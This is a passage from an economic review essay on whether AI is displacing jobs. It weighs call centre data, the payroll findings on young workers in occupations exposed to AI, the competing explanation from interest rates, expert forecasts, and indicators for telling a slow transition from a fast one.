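Call centres are a clearer case of decline. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that employment in the industry has fallen 5.3% worldwide since its peak in December 2023. At that pace, call centres would lose about 18% of their jobs in a decade, nearly as fast as farming's share of American workers fell between 1880 and 1960 (21% a decade). The decline began in rich countries, at about the time AI chatbots spread. In the middle-income countries Revelio studied, half the workers who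 moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

Some of the decline in rich countries may be work moving abroad. The Philippine industry association says its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025 (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, The Straits Times, 2026). The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that AI may make it easier to trade labour between countries by removing language barriers. An early AI feature that translated eBay listings raised exports by 17.5%. As with American factories in the late twentieth century, it is hard to separate jobs lost to machines from jobs that moved abroad.

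### The pace of occupational change

The Budget Lab at Yale, which Martha Gimbel directs, has compared the years since ChatGPT with the early years of computers and the internet. According to the blogger Friedman, Gimbel and colleagues built an index of occupational dissimilarity from the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey. Such an index usually gives the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the old mix, which is half of the churn measure that Deming and colleagues used for the longer American record.

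The Yale comparison uses the index to measure how far the mix of jobs moved over the same number of months, starting from November 2022 for AI, 1984 for the commercial computer and 1996 for the commercial internet. The first report covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, and a Brookings commentary by the same researchers reported a broadly stable labour market. The result was the same in the 2026 Brookings review, which described the comparison with three years of data. The mix of jobs had changed at about the same pace as after 1984 and 1996, and the pace had not increased since ChatGPT's release.

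That is good evidence against a sudden upheaval, but the comparison is less reassuring than it seems. The 1990s and 2000s were part of the calmest stretch in the long churn series. The computer's largest effects on office work also came well after 1984, so an economist studying the first three years of the computer era would have learned little about the next thirty.

An index for the whole workforce can also change little while one group does badly. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 hold 8% of all jobs, and two-fifths of those jobs, or 3.2% of all employment, are in occupations highly exposed to AI. If a fifth of these exposed jobs disappeared and the same number appeared elsewhere, the index would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points.

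### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of harm concerns workers aged 22 to 25. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly records covering millions of workers from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment in this age group fell by 6% in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, while employment of older workers in those occupations rose by 6% to 9%.

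In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that young workers' employment had fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations since November 2022 and grown by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Their employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. Most of the gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist their own work.

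Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, blame interest rates instead. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI. They examined 238 million American job advertisements and found that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT was released. The Federal Reserve had begun its fastest series of interest rate rises in forty years that March. About 38% of workers in the most exposed occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, which they consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs, compared with fewer than 2% of workers in the least exposed occupations. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), by Morgan Frank and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about the timing, according to the Brookings review.

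Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain why a general hiring freeze would look like a problem for young workers. Suppose an occupation has equal numbers of workers of every age from 22 to 65, and for a year employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds are hired, so the 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. Consistent with a general freeze, advertisements for junior and senior posts in the exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

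This arithmetic explains why a hiring freeze shows up first among the youngest workers, but it works the same way whether interest rates or AI caused the freeze.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) control for interest rates by comparing young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI within the same firm in the same month. Suppose a retailer employs 50 young software developers and 50 young warehouse workers. If higher interest rates lead it to cut both groups to 45, the comparison shows no effect of exposure to AI. If it instead has 45 warehouse workers and 38 developers, the number of developers has fallen by about 16% relative to warehouse workers, which is the size of the effect they estimated.

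The comparison would still mislead if higher interest rates led the retailer to shelve new software while its warehouses stayed busy. Both sides cite a 2020 study by Zens and colleagues on this point. Iscenko and Curto Millet point to its finding that rate changes hit people in easily automated tasks harder. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the Stanford economists matched the study's estimates to measures of AI exposure and found that the exposed occupations were less sensitive to interest rates on average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to them but has little exposure to AI. Both findings can be true because the jobs that looked easy to automate in 2020 were often not the ones that chatbots can help with. The Stanford reply is more relevant here, though the estimates cover broad occupations and do not separate young workers from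 old.

The critics' stronger argument is about timing. Almost half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, before OpenAI sold a version of ChatGPT for companies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that other causes probably explain at least part of the early decline. When they compare workers within the same firm, the effect becomes statistically clear only in 2024. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which a shock in 2022 does not easily explain.

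The August update gives further reasons for caution. The gap shrinks after allowing for education, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Comparisons of workers within firms have also become more sensitive to the exact method. A Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline among young workers, but the decline was no greater at workplaces that had adopted AI. Its data cover only the first two years or so of adoption, when the American effect was also hard to detect. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Torsten Slok of Apollo attributes young people's troubles to a market in which firms hire and dismiss few people.

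Most plausibly, interest rates and the end of a hiring boom started the decline, and AI has contributed to it since about 2024. How much AI has contributed is unknown.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little change in base pay in jobs exposed to AI. But *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that new graduates in the college subjects most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to have work at first, and that their initial earnings were 13% lower, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. These findings can both be true, because the salary for a junior programmer may hold steady while people who would have become junior programmers take worse-paid jobs elsewhere. Similarly, when local telephone exchanges no longer needed operators, some teenagers became waitresses instead.

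### Whether job losses appear before new jobs

Employment statistics might make AI look more harmful than it is if they record lost jobs sooner than new ones. Esposito and Zhang (2026), who both work at micro1, a company that recruits people to help train AI systems, made this argument in November in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. They argue that an established firm can use a new technology to save labour almost at once, because it already has products and customers. An entrepreneur starting a business with the same technology has to finish the product and find buyers before hiring anyone.

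Their evidence comes from the spread of computers. Between 1982 and 1998, new American firms added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year, while existing firms together lost almost a million a year. By 1998, firms that first hired someone in 1978 or later employed 42% of payroll workers. These totals partly reflect how the jobs are counted, since a firm in its first year can only add jobs. They also do not show that computers caused the new firms to form.

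The comparison between industries comes closer to a test. By 1982, existing firms in industries whose workers were one standard deviation more exposed to automation patents had lost additional jobs equal to about 5% of the industry's 1978 employment. New firms there had made up less than 1%. By 1998 the estimated loss was 9.4% and the estimated gain at newer firms was 5.9%, but the margins of error are so wide that either could be zero. The evidence for early losses is therefore much stronger than the evidence that new firms later made up for them.

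Esposito and Zhang also built a model in which AI makes computing 50% more efficient. If the whole improvement arrives at once, paid hours fall by 4.6% immediately and take about three years to recover. If it spreads over seven years, hours never fall by more than about 0.25%, because new products and growing sales make up for the hours saved as the savings occur. The model covers a single improvement, so it does not show what would happen if AI kept improving quickly. It also assumes that people can do the work the new products need, an assumption that models of advanced AI drop.

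Across 72 American industries, exposure to AI had no clear link with job losses at existing workplaces or job gains at new ones between late 2022 and early 2026. Esposito and Zhang's model predicts this result if AI is spreading gradually, but they acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls.

Signs of new work are easier to find outside payrolls. Studies that Esposito and Zhang cite estimate that generative AI has raised the number of new firms by 10% to 20% in industries where it helps founders most. The number of American businesses with no employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million. But most of these businesses are part-time, and the count does not show whether AI contributed to the increase.

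Esposito and Zhang propose dividing the paid hours in new activities by the paid hours that machines have displaced. A result above one would mean that new work more than replaces the old. Their rough estimate for American jobs from 1990 to 2018 was 1.09 or 2.92, depending on whether they counted occupations that shrank relative to total employment or only those that shrank outright. That range is too wide for the ratio to be much use as a warning yet.

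### What forecasters expect

The most careful survey of expert opinion is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the Forecasting Research Institute. Between October 2025 and February 2026, it surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete it.

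Participants first judged how capable AI would be by 2030, whether or not firms had adopted it. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

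On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the slow one 45.0% and the rapid one 12.6%. Economists disagreed widely about the rapid scenario, with a quarter putting its chance at 6.7% or less and another quarter at 20% or more.

The participants then forecast the economy, first taking everything into account and then assuming each of the three scenarios in turn. These are the economists' median forecasts overall and with rapid progress:

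| Measure | Recent level | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in output | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults working or seeking work | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | about 4% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Labour share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 10.1% | 24.2% | 40.0% | 62.0% |

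Unemployment stays low even in the rapid AI scenario because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed. The share of adults in the labour force is a better measure of the loss. Ageing would lower that share anyway, so Karger and colleagues compared the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which the share is 59.2% in 2050. The share is 4.2 points lower in the rapid scenario, or about 11 million of today's 270 million adults, which they round to 10 million.

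The AI specialists expected larger effects if AI advances rapidly, including growth of 5.3% a year and a labour share of 40% by 2050. Some industry forecasts are far more severe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10% to 20% within five years.

Economists are also less certain than the medians suggest. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' ranges for 2050 under rapid progress, the middle 80% of the distribution ran from just under 45% to almost 65% of adults in the labour force. The low end would mean that tens of millions of people had left work, while the high end is above today's level. Most of the disagreement was about what very capable AI would do to the economy rather than whether it would arrive.

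The survey is weaker support for a slow transition than its medians suggest, because the forecasters relied on familiar historical precedents. Economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow adoption, and they cited electricity, cars and personal computers. The survey is therefore not separate evidence for anyone already convinced by those precedents. The sample is also small, and the economists who responded were younger and more often European than the full group invited, though adjusting for experience and region made little difference.

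Some of the survey's answers already look dated. Workers reported in 2026 that generative AI assisted 6.3% of their hours. If the two measures are comparable, that share has already risen more than 40% of the way from the survey's starting point to its overall forecast for 2030. The survey closed months before an AI system proved more efficient than experts at designing AI experiments. Forecasters would probably give the slow scenario less weight now, but this would not settle their larger disagreement about economic effects.

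Forecasts about particular occupations are even less reliable. In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects skilled trades and factory work to shrink from 13% of the labour force to 8% by 2050, while office and professional work holds at about 20%. In Liu and colleagues' model, by contrast, which leaves out robots, manual workers fare better than office workers. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* cites Geoffrey Hinton's advice, about ten years ago, to stop training radiologists. Hinton was largely right about the technology, and American regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging. But radiologists are now in short supply, because an ageing population needs more scans and reading them is only part of the job.

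### Telling a slow transition from the start of a fast one

A calm labour market in 2026 is to be expected early in either a slow or a fast transition. Suppose that AI displaces 0.25% of jobs every year in a slow transition, while in a fast one it displaces 0.07% in the first year and the rate doubles every year after that. After four years, AI has displaced 1% of jobs in the slow case and 1.05% in the fast case, a difference too small for any survey to detect. After eight years, it has displaced 2% in the slow case and almost 18% in the fast case.

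Displacement may not double every year, since the spread of many technologies, including the electric motor, sped up and then levelled off. But the example shows why we can learn so little from the level of unemployment at this stage. The economists in the Chicago survey expected unemployment in 2030 to be only one percentage point higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress, and an ordinary recession can raise it by more than that.

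The rate of change is a better guide, and the Yale index is useful because it measures that rate. If the mix of occupations began to shift clearly faster than it did after 1984 and 1996, and continued to do so for several quarters, the slow case would become much less likely. The faster shift would also need a cause other than a recession, since recessions change the mix of jobs too.

Changes among experienced workers would be an earlier warning. So far firms have mostly adjusted by hiring fewer young people, which would happen even in a gradual decline. Once an occupation shrinks faster than workers retire or leave on their own, employers have to dismiss people in mid-career. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no comparable gap among experienced workers by June 2026. Esposito and Zhang report that Revelio's tracker showed employment in the most exposed occupations 7% behind for workers of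 all ages by August, and 20% behind for the youngest. If the 7% figure is right and continues to grow, the trouble is spreading beyond new recruits.

Several projects now monitor for this. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the payroll figures every month. The *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses unemployment insurance claims, which should quickly show dismissals of experienced workers. These claims would largely miss graduates who never found a first job, because many new graduates do not qualify for benefits (Oman Observer, *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, 2026).

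If high interest rates caused the slump, hiring of young people in exposed occupations should recover along with other hiring as rates fall. If the gap persisted through a general recovery, it would be hard to blame on anything that happened in 2022.

Iscenko and Curto Millet recommend tracking wages and job advertisements as well as employment. A drop in pay for experienced workers in occupations exposed to AI would suggest that AI is replacing their skills, and would be harder to explain by a pause in hiring.

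None of these signs shows whether new work is replacing the old. To find out, economists would need to see whether the businesses started in the past few years begin to hire, and to follow the people who would once have been hired into exposed occupations. The young women who would have become telephone operators mostly found other work, often at similar pay, but the graduates in the Census Bureau study have so far done worse.
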